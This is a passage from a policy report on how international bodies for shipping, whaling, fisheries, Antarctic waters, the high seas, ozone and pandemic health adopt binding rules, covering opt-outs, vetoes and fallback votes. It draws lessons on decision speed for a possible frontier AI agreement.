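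The Pacific island states argue that waiting is not neutral. "Another year of delay is also a choice," said Simon Kofe, a minister from Tuvalu, and the most vulnerable countries bear the consequences. Islands Business' *Pacific warns IMO against weakening shipping climate framework* (2026) reports his view that the framework is already a hard compromise, so any renegotiation should only strengthen it. He also said that a small state "must be able to rely on the Rules". A procedure that lets two thirds decide does little for such a state if the others insist on waiting for everyone to agree.

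The islands have reason to doubt that more time will produce unity. Vanuatu's representative, Nigel Morrison, said that after nearly a decade of talks delegations were still making the same speeches. In a statement attached to the draft outline, Tonga warned that the outline only put off the main disputes until the next session. The World Resources Institute warns in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that members could give up the framework's ambition "in pursuit of consensus". The outline already concedes a good deal, and the United States and Saudi Arabia have not agreed to a mandatory carbon price in return.

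Members may also have avoided a vote because the framework's supporters were not sure of winning it. If the 59 states that backed the text in the spring had all voted to adopt it, 30 votes against would have defeated it. Nearly 100 delegations spoke at that meeting, so about 40 were not among the 59, though some of those might have abstained. A failed vote could have ended the framework, whereas deferral kept some version of it under consideration. Members may therefore have sought consensus partly because they preferred it and partly to avoid defeat. Carbon Brief notes that even the weaker replacement text is not guaranteed a majority.

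Some governments have other options while the IMO waits. The EU already limits the greenhouse gas intensity of the energy used by ships calling at its ports, under a regulation that served as a model for part of the framework. Shipowners worry about paying several times for the same emissions, and the International Chamber of Shipping, their main trade body, wants a global measure to replace such regional charges. Tuvalu has no comparable market. It may revive its levy proposal, and Kofe said the country would consider taking its case to the International Court of Justice.

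## Whales, fish and ocean protected areas: opt-outs, vetoes and a fallback vote

Governments that disliked the shipping carbon price fought to stop its adoption, partly because opting out would not have exempted their ships from it in foreign ports. Opting out is more useful in whaling and fishing, because a country that rejects a catch limit can usually keep hunting or fishing. Four bodies that govern the sea differ in how they treat such a country.

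| Body | How members adopt a measure | What a member that disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| International Whaling Commission | Three quarters of the votes | Opt out without giving a reason |
| South Pacific fisheries commission | Consensus, then three quarters of the votes | Opt out on limited grounds, which a panel reviews |
| Antarctic marine living resources commission | Consensus | Block the measure, or let it pass and opt out |
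| High Seas Treaty, on protected areas | Consensus, then three quarters of the votes | Opt out on limited grounds |

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits in the Schedule, an annex to its 1946 treaty. Under Articles III and V, members can amend the Schedule by three quarters of the votes cast. An amendment takes effect after 90 days and needs no ratification, but it does not bind a government that objects within that time. The first objection gives the other members at least 90 more days to object, so no country has to keep to a limit that a competitor has escaped. However many governments object, the amendment still binds the rest, whereas under tacit acceptance in shipping enough objections can stop an amendment for everyone.

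In 1972, a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but the IWC rejected the idea. Over the next decade, many countries that did not hunt whales joined the commission. In July 1982, members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. That was one more vote than the proposal needed. Assembling the majority had taken ten years, and whalers had more than three more years before the limits took effect.

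Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987. The other main whaling countries escaped the ban in different ways:

- **Norway** kept its objection. It had also objected in 1985 to the protected status of the minke whales it hunts in the northeast Atlantic, according to the International Whaling Commission (1998). It resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and set its own quota of 296 whales, as EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban* recounts. That was about a sixth of the 1,790 that the biologist Sidney Holt, in *Dealing in whales*, gives as the limit before the moratorium.
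- **Iceland** did not object in time. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. The Dutch Treaty Database records protests from France and Germany, which called the moratorium an essential part of the treaty. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.
- **Japan** withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted under permits for scientific research, which the treaty allows. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. In September 2018, members rejected its proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27, and it left the IWC in June 2019.

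A country can easily get around a deadline for objections if it can leave and come back on new terms, as Iceland did. Japan's case suggests that an opt-out can keep a reluctant state inside an organisation, since Japan eventually left after giving up its objection, while Norway, which had a valid one, stayed. The comparison is only suggestive, because Japan also had a longer dispute with the IWC over Antarctic hunting. Japan ended that hunting when it left and now hunts only in its own waters.

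The American pressure on Japan was similar to the threats over the shipping carbon price, but in Japan's case a powerful country used its market to enforce a majority decision rather than to prevent one.

The campaign group EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024 under objections, reservations and research permits, or outside the IWC. Even so, the reported catch fell from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. Of the 2023 total, whalers took 550 under objections or reservations or in breach of the rules, and countries outside the IWC took 294. Most of the rest were subsistence catches by indigenous communities, which the IWC permits. The moratorium does not explain the whole decline, since demand for whale meat also fell and hunters had already depleted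 many stocks.

An objection can also weaken oversight of the hunting that continues. The Animal Welfare Institute, another campaign group, says Norway has dropped many of its own controls and refuses to give data to the IWC.

The IWC got a very strict rule by accepting that it would not bind every member. Whaling countries with vetoes would hardly have accepted a catch limit of zero, and more of them might have left if they had been unable to opt out. The limit has since been hard to change because that also takes a three-quarters majority. The 1982 decision called for a scientific review by 1990 and allowed for new catch limits afterwards. IWC scientists worked out a method for setting safe quotas, but three quarters of the members have never agreed to use it. An AI agreement with a similar voting rule could adopt a strict limit and then be unable to relax it after the reason for it had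 gone.

### A fish quota that objections undid

An opt-out does more damage when the objector takes a large share of a limited stock. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), one of the regional bodies that decide how much fishing fleets may catch, limited the total 1995 catch of Greenland halibut to 27,000 tonnes. Its members voted, by a margin of one, to give Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400.

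The EU objected and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes. Together, the Canadian and EU quotas came to 34,930 tonnes, well above the total allowed for all fleets. Within days, Canadian patrol boats fired warning shots at the *Estai*, a Spanish trawler in international waters, and seized it. A settlement in April gave the EU a larger share than NAFO had given it, in return for independent observers on every vessel.

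Whales killed under objection were a small part of the previous catch, but in the halibut case one objection was enough to make the total catch limit meaningless. Frontier AI is closer to the halibut case, since an opt-out by the United States or China would free many of the leading developers from a limit.

Governments setting up a new fisheries body for the South Pacific tried to prevent this. Under Article 16 of their 2009 convention, in force since 2012, members can decide by a three-quarters vote when consensus fails. Article 17 gives a member 60 days to object, but only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or other relevant international law. The objecting member must also adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect. A panel, normally of three experts, then reviews the objection and the alternative.

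Russia used the procedure in 2013 after members gave it no share of the jack mackerel quota. The panel agreed that this was unjustified discrimination but found that the quota Russia had given itself was not equivalent to the original measure. It recommended that Russia fish only if other members were going to leave part of the total uncaught. Ecuador objected in 2018 because it wanted a larger share, and the panel rejected both of its grounds. Each review ended within about five months of the quota decision.

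A five-month wait is reasonable if it keeps a quota intact during a fishing year. It would be slow for an AI rule, because the time horizon of the best models would grow about 2.6-fold over those months at METR's current doubling time. The requirement for an equivalent alternative could still suit AI testing standards, since a country might be able to show that its own test detects the same dangerous ability.

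Existing bodies can adopt such safeguards too, but slowly. In 2007, NAFO's members agreed on an amendment that requires reasons for objections and lets panels review them. It entered into force in 2017.

### Antarctic waters: two protected areas in 17 years

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing around Antarctica. It has 27 members, including the EU, and meets every October in Hobart, Australia. Article XII of its convention requires consensus on matters of substance. Article IX also lets members opt out of a measure by saying within 90 days that they cannot accept it.

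In 2009, members committed to a system of marine protected areas, zones in which they restrict or ban fishing, and created a small one south of the South Orkney Islands. The second, in the Ross Sea, took much longer. Members began considering proposals in 2012 and failed to agree in 2013, when Common Dreams (2013) reported that Russia and Ukraine had resisted most. The sponsors kept revising the plan, met China's concerns in 2015 and Russia's in 2016, and members adopted it in October 2016.

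For the Ocean's *Antarctic ecosystems on the line* (2025) puts the Ross Sea protected area at 2 million square kilometres and the South Orkney one at 95,000. A consensus body can therefore adopt a large protected area, but the Ross Sea sponsors had to shrink theirs, allow some research fishing and accept an expiry date 35 years after it took effect. Any member could then let the protection lapse by refusing to renew it, as happened with the WTO's moratorium on digital duties.

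Members have created no protected area since. The pending proposals would cover another 4.6 million square kilometres off East Antarctica, in the Weddell Sea and around the Antarctic Peninsula. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) attributes the failure at the 2025 meeting to vetoes by Russia and China. Concessions have not always brought agreement. The sponsors of the East Antarctic proposal had cut it from seven areas to three by 2015, but ten years later Russia wanted it split into three separate proposals and China questioned the baseline data.

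A country that opposes a protected area has reasons to block it rather than let the others adopt it and then opt out. If it opted out, it would be publicly fishing in a reserve that everyone else respected, and it would have accepted the principle that CCAMLR can close large areas. A veto avoids both problems, and the country does not have to defend it once the meeting ends.

The need for consensus has also caused existing protection to lapse. In 2024, members did not renew a temporary measure that spread the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, across four zones. According to Fish Focus, CCAMLR's scientists concluded that the resulting concentration of fishing was "not precautionary", but the 2025 meeting did not agree on a replacement.

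At the latest meeting, in October 2026, members tried to settle krill catches and the Antarctic Peninsula protected area together. China and Norway, which both have krill fleets, had been promoting a system that would allow larger catches and also establish the protected area (De Augustinis, 2026, *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*). Argentina and Chile, which sponsored the protected area, worked on its text throughout the meeting. Members adopted neither the larger catches nor the protected area. It was the tenth year in a row without a new protected area (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*).

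Some participants think they came close. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), which carries a statement by the campaign Antarctica2030, reports that key members agreed to hold an extra meeting before the next annual session to work on both subjects. China also proposed its own protected area for the first time. That could mean it now accepts the idea, but Walters (2026), in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, found that China had also tried to rewrite the region's conservation rules along lines Russia had pushed for. If the rewritten rules made reserves weaker or easier to end, China's proposal would be a mixed gain for conservation.

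CCAMLR cannot adopt a measure if a fishing nation objects, so the measures it does adopt usually cover every fleet that matters. Getting this coverage has meant long delays and, in the Ross Sea, a less strict measure.

### Why Antarctic bodies keep agreeing

Antarctic diplomats adopt decisions every year even though they decide by consensus. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (Van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) examines what these agreements reveal, using a mathematical model and the records of the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, a separate annual meeting that governs the continent, also by consensus.

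In the model, a member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, so a proposal can pass even if nobody supports it. Let *x* be how demanding a proposal is, from 0 to 1. An opposed member loses *gx* if the proposal passes. If it vetoes the proposal, it gives up *b*, the benefit of reaching some decision; incurs *c*, the loss from casting a veto; and risks *F*, the discounted value of future cooperation. It will stand aside as long as *x* is no greater than (*b* + *c* + *F*)/*g*.

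If *g* is 1, *b* and *c* are each 0.1, and *F* is 0.4, the member will let through anything up to 0.6. If relations with the others worsen and *F* falls to 0.1, the limit drops to 0.3, even though the member's opinion of the proposal has not changed. As in Underdal's law, the member with the lowest limit determines how strict a proposal can be.

A second result is that the prospect of compromise can weaken the threat that deters a veto. Suppose two members take turns proposing, a veto carries a penalty of 0.5, and each member values the next round at 80% of the present one. The member responding to a proposal would accept up to 0.5 in any case, and up to 0.9 if a veto would end all meaningful cooperation. But that threat isn't believable, because the responding member knows that after a veto the proposer would gain more by offering a milder text. It becomes believable if the rules forbid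 milder proposals. Negotiators who always return with a weaker draft may thus give members less reason to avoid a veto, though a body that never allowed redrafting could hardly have created the Ross Sea area.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina also trained pairs of simulated learners to play a version of this game. In the setting with the longest expected relationship, the pairs agreed in 95% of rounds, but only 0.3% of pairs followed rules that neither learner could ever gain by breaking. In the other pairs, at least one learner could gain by breaking its rules in some situation, typically after a dispute. When the learners started with more optimistic expectations, they agreed in 77% of rounds, and about 38% of pairs followed rules that neither could gain by breaking. The researchers did not fit the simulation to any real institution, so the exact numbers mean little outside it, but they do show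 that frequent agreement is compatible with arrangements that would not survive a serious quarrel.

The historical analysis started with 1,595 working papers that governments submitted between 1991 and 2025. It compared 276 proposals to revise existing arrangements with 90 proposals for new ones. Members adopted 80% of the revisions at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of the new proposals. They seldom rejected new proposals outright. They deferred or referred 30%, agreed to 24% without adopting a formal instrument, and recorded no agreement on 7%.

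In 2022, for example, every member of the meeting's environmental committee but one supported special protection for emperor penguins. China still considered it premature in 2026, and Russia supported that view. Yet in 2025 China had co-sponsored a revised management plan for a single penguin colony, which passed. If members had rejected that revision, the old plan could have stayed in force, whereas rejecting special protection leaves the species with no new protection.

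The gap between revisions and new proposals is less clear than the headline figures suggest:

- It shrinks from 42 to 28 percentage points after adjusting for the period, the subject and the route through the meeting, with a 95% interval of 17 to 41.
- Many revisions follow reviews that the treaty system requires every few years, and only arrangements that members have already accepted can come up for revision.
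- The researchers sorted proposals mainly by words in their titles, relied partly on AI models to code the outcomes, and noticed the pattern before they measured it.
- Much of the gap closes with time. Among proposals they could follow for two further meetings, members adopted 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals. The adjusted difference was 10 points, and it was no longer statistically significant under two alternative ways of coding the data.

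The last point suggests that consensus here mostly delays new measures rather than preventing them. A delay of two annual meetings may be tolerable for a management plan, but it would be far too long for revising a test of frontier AI models.

Bringing a measure into force can take longer than adopting it. In 2004, Antarctic Treaty members adopted a measure on insurance for tourist expeditions, and in 2005 they adopted one on liability for environmental emergencies. Neither has entered into force, because all the governments that had a vote must first approve them.

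### The High Seas Treaty's compromise

The High Seas Treaty, formally the Agreement on Marine Biological Diversity of Areas beyond National Jurisdiction, is the newest of these agreements and combines a fallback vote with a limited opt-out. It covers nearly two thirds of the ocean and lets its parties create protected areas there.

It took more than 21 years from the first UN mandate to entry into force.

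- **November 2004:** The UN General Assembly sets up a working group.
- **2011:** The group recommends starting work on a legal framework. SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' environment programme, describes the four-part package agreed that year, which included protected areas and the sharing of benefits from marine genetic resources.
- **2016–2017:** A preparatory committee meets four times. On December 24, 2017, the General Assembly calls a treaty conference, according to Climate Diplomacy.
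- **September 2018:** The conference begins.
- **June 2023:** It adopts the treaty by consensus, though Russia dissociates itself from the decision.
- **January 17, 2026:** The treaty enters into force, 120 days after the sixtieth ratification, as Article 68 requires.

Ratification took only two years and seven months of the total time. The negotiations were slow even though the conference could have voted by a two-thirds majority if consensus had failed, so a fallback vote does not guarantee quick negotiations.

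Under Article 23, the parties first seek consensus on protected areas. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that they have exhausted all efforts to agree, and then adopt the measure by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting. The measure takes effect 120 days after the meeting, without ratification.

The treaty had 100 parties by September 2026, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). If all 100 voted, 26 could defeat a protected area, compared with one at CCAMLR. In the preliminary vote, 34 could stop the parties from voting on the area at all. The preliminary vote might still matter, because some governments that favour a protected area may prefer to keep talking, as IMO members did.

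A party can opt out during the 120 days on three grounds: that the decision conflicts with the treaty or the party's rights under the law of the sea, that it unjustifiably discriminates against the party, or that the party cannot practicably comply despite reasonable efforts. The party must explain its objection in writing and, as far as practicable, adopt measures with an equivalent effect. The objection lapses after three years unless the party renews it. Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium, by contrast, has stood since 1982 without renewal.

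Objections under Article 23 do not go to a panel, so they are easier to abuse than those in the South Pacific. The French think tank IDDRI says negotiators included the opt-out "reluctantly". It probably widened participation, since a fishing nation can join without fearing that a majority will close its main grounds and leave it no recourse.

The rule is untested because the first conference of the parties is not due until January 11 to 22, 2027, in New York. The Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026) lists the secretariat, the subsidiary bodies and the funds among the matters the conference must settle first. The parties must also adopt rules of procedure by consensus, but they cannot repeat the climate talks' mistake with draft Rule 42 because the treaty itself already contains the voting rules.

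Under Article 24 of the treaty, the parties can also adopt emergency measures against serious or irreversible harm. These measures last at most two years, and the parties must first agree on procedures for adopting them.

The High Seas Treaty's three-quarters vote may do little for the blocked Antarctic reserves. *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026) notes that CCAMLR's waters largely overlap with those the treaty covers. But the treaty's parties must not undermine existing bodies, and where one already has authority, they can generally only recommend that it act. CCAMLR would again need the consent of Russia and China to act on such a recommendation.

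## Ozone and health emergencies: rules that change without new ratification

Parties to the High Seas Treaty can create protected areas without ratification, but they have not yet done so. Parties to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer have had a similar power since 1989 and have used it repeatedly. At the World Health Organization (WHO), a single official can declare an international emergency. Ozone decisions bind governments but take months to enter into force. An emergency declaration can come within days, but governments are free to ignore the advice that comes with it.

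### Two ways to tighten the ozone treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. In 1985, British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1999.

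The parties can use an adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already lists, but they need an amendment to add a chemical.

The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. Under the treaty text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, the parties must try to reach consensus and may adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote only as a last resort. At first, the parties in favour also had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. The 1990 London amendment, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, replaced that condition with separate majorities of the developing and the developed parties.

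If 140 developing and 50 developed countries vote, a proposal needs 127 votes in total, including at least 71 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. A proposal supported by every developing country and 20 developed ones would have 160 votes but still fail. The rule therefore lets either group block a proposal without giving any single country a veto.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that opposed it, with no opt-out. According to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment normally enters into force six months after the UN formally notifies governments. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and each ozone amendment has needed 20 ratifications to enter into force.

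The parties have adopted an adjustment and an amendment at the same meeting four times, which makes the two procedures easy to compare. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the dates for the first adjustment, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* covers the second.

| Meeting | Adjustment in force | Amendment in force |
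|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 (8 months) | August 1992 (25 months) |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 (10 months) | June 1994 (19 months) |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 (9 months) | November 1999 (26 months) |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 (8 months) | February 2002 (27 months) |
| Montreal, September 2007 | May 2008 (8 months) | None adopted |
| Kigali, October 2016 | None adopted | January 2019 (26 months) |

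The first two adjustments turned a promise to halve CFC consumption into a near-total ban in just over five years, as scientists found that the damage was worse than they had thought. In London, the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen, they moved the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

Including the six months' notice, an adjustment takes at least 14 to 16 months from proposal to entry into force. Tacit acceptance in shipping takes 22 months from the equivalent point. Both would be slow for frontier AI. At METR's current doubling time, the time horizon of the best models would grow 15- to 22-fold in 14 to 16 months.

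### The vote that nobody has called

The parties have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus, without a vote. The right to vote may still have influenced them, as it seems to influence the IMF's board. A government that expects to be outvoted may do better to ask for money or a later deadline than to hold out.

The 2007 adjustment is consistent with this. It brought the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) forward by ten years. HCFCs had replaced CFCs in many products. China, then the largest producer, accepted the change, and the parties promised "stable and sufficient" funding to help developing countries comply. The funding alone might have been enough to secure agreement, so the case does not show how much the possibility of a vote contributed.

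The talks on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies adopted to replace the banned chemicals, went differently. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, but they do not harm the ozone layer. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them. India and several Gulf states argued that HFCs did not belong in an ozone treaty, and for about six years the parties could not agree even to start formal negotiations. They adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, after agreeing to give India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states until 2028 to freeze their HFC use, four years longer than most developing countries got.

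The treaty also allows amendments to pass by a two-thirds vote, but outvoting India would have achieved little because India could have declined to ratify. The threat of a vote is more serious when the result binds the losers. This comparison is only suggestive, since HFCs also raised new questions about the treaty's scope and the cost of air conditioning in hot countries.

Negotiation delayed the Kigali Amendment more than ratification did. The amendment entered into force nearly ten years after it was first proposed, and negotiators spent more than seven of those years reaching agreement. The twentieth ratification came 13 months after adoption, but under its own terms the amendment could not take effect before January 1, 2019. Even then, it did not bind the United States, which ratified it only in October 2022.

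Later changes can be quicker because the parties can now tighten the HFC limits by adjustment. Under the amendment's text, published by the Government of Canada, they can also use adjustments to revise the figures for how strongly each gas warms the planet.

### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. Several features of the problem and the treaty, other than the adjustment procedure, could explain this success.

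- **Few producers:** A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore cut supply without having to monitor everyone who owned a refrigerator.
- **Substitutes:** The same companies could sell replacements. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. But replacements for many uses were not yet on the market when governments signed the treaty, so the limits also encouraged companies to develop them.
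- **Trade measures:** Article 4, reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy or sell.
- **A fund:** In London, the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years than rich ones to meet the original limits.

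The trade measures and the fund probably explain much of why nearly every country joined, but their effects are hard to separate because both applied to the same countries at about the same time. Substitutes help explain why governments were willing to keep tightening the limits.

The adjustment procedure explains only why some decisions took effect sooner. At each of the four meetings that produced both an adjustment and an amendment, the same governments, companies and fund were involved, yet the adjustment entered into force nine to 19 months earlier. Some of that gap may reflect the difficulty of regulating new chemicals, but most of it comes from the wait for ratification. The procedure could not make governments willing to act. IMO members have a comparable procedure and still have not adopted a carbon price for shipping.

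Frontier AI also has few producers, but it is less clear what a developer would sell instead if states told it to stop building more capable models.

### Health regulations that bind unless a state rejects them

WHO's International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous outbreaks and to avoid unnecessary restrictions on travel and trade. Members make these rules at their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt regulations by a simple majority, although members normally seek consensus. The regulations then bind every member that does not reject them, or enter a reservation to part of them, within a set period.

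This is an opt-out, as in whaling, so a rejection exempts only the government that makes it. Members adopted the current version in May 2005, and it entered into force in June 2007. In 2022, they shortened the timetable for later amendments. Governments have ten months instead of 18 to reject an amendment, and it enters into force after 12 months instead of 24. Both periods run from the day WHO notifies governments of the amendment.

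The regulations also authorise WHO's Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" without a meeting of states. The Director-General consults the country where the outbreak is happening and normally asks a committee of independent experts for advice. The country cannot veto the declaration. If the two sides still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General decides after hearing the experts' advice.

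### January 2020, day by day

The best-known use of this power came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, generally known as Tedros, was Director-General. Most of the following dates come from a log published by WHO (2020).

- **December 31, 2019:** WHO's office in China notices a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website about cases of viral pneumonia.
- **January 5:** WHO sends details to all member states and advises precautions.
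- **January 9:** WHO reports that Chinese authorities have identified a new coronavirus.
- **January 13:** Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China.
- **January 14:** WHO tweets that Chinese investigators have found "no clear evidence" of spread between people. At a press briefing, it says that limited spread is possible.
- **January 21:** WHO's regional office says it is now very clear that at least some spread between people is occurring.
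- **January 22:** Tedros convenes 15 experts. They cannot agree, and he asks them to continue the next day.
- **January 23:** Wuhan suspends public transport. Chinese officials report 557 confirmed cases, 17 of them fatal. The experts split evenly, and Tedros does not declare an emergency.
- **January 28:** Tedros meets President Xi Jinping in Beijing.
- **January 29:** Tedros announces that the committee will meet again, citing spread between people outside China.
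- **January 30:** The experts agree that the outbreak is an emergency, and Tedros declares one. China now has 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths.

The declaration came 30 days after WHO first noticed the outbreak and eight days after the experts first met. In the week before the declaration, confirmed cases in China rose almost 14-fold, though some of the increase probably came from wider testing.

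States had delegated the decision, but the experts' disagreement still delayed it. According to WHO's statement on the January 22–23 meeting (WHO, 2020), several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the regulations offered only a "restrictive and binary" choice between an emergency and none. They suggested creating an intermediate level of alert.

Tedros could have overruled the committee in January 2020, since it only advises, but he waited for its experts to agree. In July 2022 he did overrule it, declaring an emergency over mpox although nine of the 15 experts were opposed.

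An independent panel that later reviewed the pandemic thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by January 22 (Health Policy Watch, *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*). But the panel doubted that declaring the emergency eight days earlier would have changed much, because so many countries did little after the declaration (Medical Xpress, 2021).

### What the declaration could not compel

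With the declaration, Tedros issued "temporary recommendations", which the regulations define as non-binding. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) urged countries to find and isolate cases, trace contacts and share data. It did not recommend any travel or trade restrictions.

The next day, President Trump suspended entry for most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. On February 3, a senior health official in Oman told a government committee about WHO's advice and learned half an hour later that Oman would suspend flights to and from China. He told Eaton and Humphreys that how to respond to a pandemic was "a question for national governments" (*The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, 2020).

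Under the regulations, a government that significantly interferes with international traffic must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot penalise it.

Countries had ignored WHO's travel advice before, during the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) reports that 58 of the 187 countries it could classify either barred foreigners who had recently been in affected countries or put other substantial restrictions on them. During COVID-19, virtually every country adopted some border measure, according to *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* (Lee, Grépin and colleagues, 2021).

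These governments were not clearly wrong. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* criticises the restrictions as often discriminatory and adopted without adequate evidence. But Lee and colleagues' review of 29 studies found that limiting travel out of Wuhan was highly effective early on, though few studies looked at measures elsewhere. If WHO's advice had been binding, it might have prevented some restrictions that slowed the virus.

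Travel restrictions can also delay warning of the next outbreak. Eaton and Humphreys point out that a government has a reason to hide an outbreak if it expects others to close their borders. An AI developer or its government might similarly delay reporting an incident if it expected an immediate shutdown.

### A faster alarm in 2026

Tedros acted much faster in May 2026, when a rare species of Ebola virus, Bundibugyo, broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the virus on May 15, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2026). Uganda confirmed two imported cases over the next day or so, and Tedros declared an emergency early on May 17.

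Tedros said three days later that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the experts (WHO, 2026). The regulations allowed it because he had first consulted both countries. The experts met on May 19 and agreed with him.

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, WHO declared an emergency more than four months after it announced the outbreak. The basic power to declare one was the same in 2014, 2020 and 2026, so the rule alone does not determine how quickly an official acts. Experience probably matters too. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* recounts that WHO's first declaration, over swine flu in 2009, drew criticism for spreading unnecessary fear. Officials may wait longer after being blamed for a false alarm and act faster after being blamed for a late one.

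The fast declaration in 2026 did not contain the epidemic. When Tedros made it, Congo had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and the virus had already been spreading undetected. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by November 17, and calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. No approved vaccine or treatment existed when the outbreak began. An earlier declaration could have helped only as far as people were able to act on it.

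### The 2024 amendments and the American rejection

After COVID-19, WHO's members began two sets of negotiations, one to amend the health regulations and the other to write a new treaty.

Members adopted the amendments by consensus on June 1, 2024. Among other changes, they create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". In January 2020, the experts had asked for a level below the existing emergency, so this change would not have solved their problem. A Director-General who is unsure whether an outbreak is serious enough still has to choose between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing.

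WHO notified governments of the amendments in September 2024, and most had until July 19, 2025 to reject them. The United States rejected them on July 18. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the amendments threatened American sovereignty. Tedros replied that the amendments did not allow WHO to order lockdowns or travel restrictions. The United States was already leaving WHO, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

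The amendments entered into force for most other countries on September 19, 2025, less than 16 months after adoption. The United States could exempt itself from them but could not stop the others, whereas at the WTO an American objection has kept the appeals court empty for years. This opt-out rule helps when the other countries can achieve something without the objector. They can still warn one another about outbreaks if the United States has rejected the new rules, though they lose a good deal if American laboratories share less.

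### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, has been slower. In December 2021, members decided to negotiate it and aimed to finish in May 2024, but they did not adopt it until May 20, 2025. The day before, Slovakia had demanded a vote in committee, where 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained. Under a consensus rule, Slovakia could have blocked the agreement.

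Members adopted the treaty without settling how countries would share pathogens. Scientists need samples and genetic sequences quickly to develop tests and vaccines. Developing countries waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, so those that provide samples and sequences want a guaranteed share of the resulting products. Members left the details to an annex, and the treaty cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex. The treaty will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force and will bind only the countries that ratify it.

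The annex was due in May 2026, but the Assembly extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from the African countries and the European Union. Both would rely on a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts. They differ on where to keep samples and data, who may use them and on what terms, and when users must give something in return.

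The September round ended without consensus, although *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found delegates moving closer together. A few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another round in November, members repeated that they intended to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they do, they will have spent almost five and a half years on the text before ratification can start, whereas the amendments to the regulations took about three years and four months from start to entry into force.

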